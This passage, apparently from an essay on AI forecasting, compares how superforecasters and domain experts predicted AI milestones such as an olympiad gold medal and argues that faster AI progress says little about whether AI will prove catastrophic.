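The median superforecaster had expected the olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on much the same question. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each of the four outcomes and multiplying the results gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That greatly overstates the evidence for the experts, because the four outcomes aren't independent. They all came from the same wave of better language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

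Looking only at the AI questions would also be unfair, because superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over the whole set. Both groups were too hopeful about climate technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Somebody who classed both AI and carbon capture as promising new technologies and corrected for hype would have made their carbon capture forecasts better and their AI forecasts worse.

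Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing will change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. So the sceptics' starting point, that the world changes slowly, was a good guide to most of these questions, though it would have led to the wrong answer about the olympiad.

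Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about right on a test of AI research skills. It was too low on simple computer tasks, where the forecast was 60 percent and the actual score was 72.6 percent. It was also 20 points too low on a test of hacking.

### Fast is not the same as dangerous

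The tournament's errors about AI count against any reference class that people used to predict slow progress, including the history of failed AI predictions and the general rule that technology takes longer than enthusiasts expect. They also weaken some of the sceptics' reasons. One sceptic had said that his view would be very different for the 22nd century or later, because he expected powerful AI, and then trouble from it, to take a long time, and someone who reasons like that should now be more worried.

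They leave open whether capable AI will cause a catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups already thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. Suppose that a sceptic gives 90 percent to AI of this kind, puts the total risk at 0.12 percent, and thinks there is no risk without such AI. If she becomes certain that it is coming, her estimate rises only to

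0.12% / 0.9 ≈ 0.13%

It could rise further if she also decides that AI will soon surpass people at everything, which the sceptics expected to take much longer. But the main disagreement was about what goals such an AI would have and whether it could kill everybody, and a gold medal in mathematics is very little evidence about either.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so knowing who forecasts best does little to settle whose estimate of that risk to trust.

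### What a useful test needs

A test of rival classes has to meet three conditions. People must state their predictions beforehand, because almost any class will fit a known outcome. The classes must imply different odds for the outcome, or the result can't favour one class over another. And the outcome must come before the event in dispute, early enough for people to act on what they learn.

The METR question qualifies as a test because both groups wrote down their forecasts in 2023 and the answer is due by the end of 2030. A yes would favour the people who started from the mammoths by 25 to 1, because they gave it a 25 percent chance and the sceptics gave it 1 percent. A no would favour the sceptics by only about 1.3 to 1 (0.99 to 0.75). The test would be better if it also covered motives, since, as one sceptic pointed out, an AI could have all three abilities, perhaps only barely, without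 ever using them to hurt anyone.

The superforecasters and the experts gave different odds on the olympiad gold medal because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. They committed to their forecasts in advance, and the result came in before any catastrophe, but it didn't test how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks AI is like a jet engine and someone who thinks it is like a rival species could both expect it to become very good at mathematics, so the medal is no reason to prefer either comparison.
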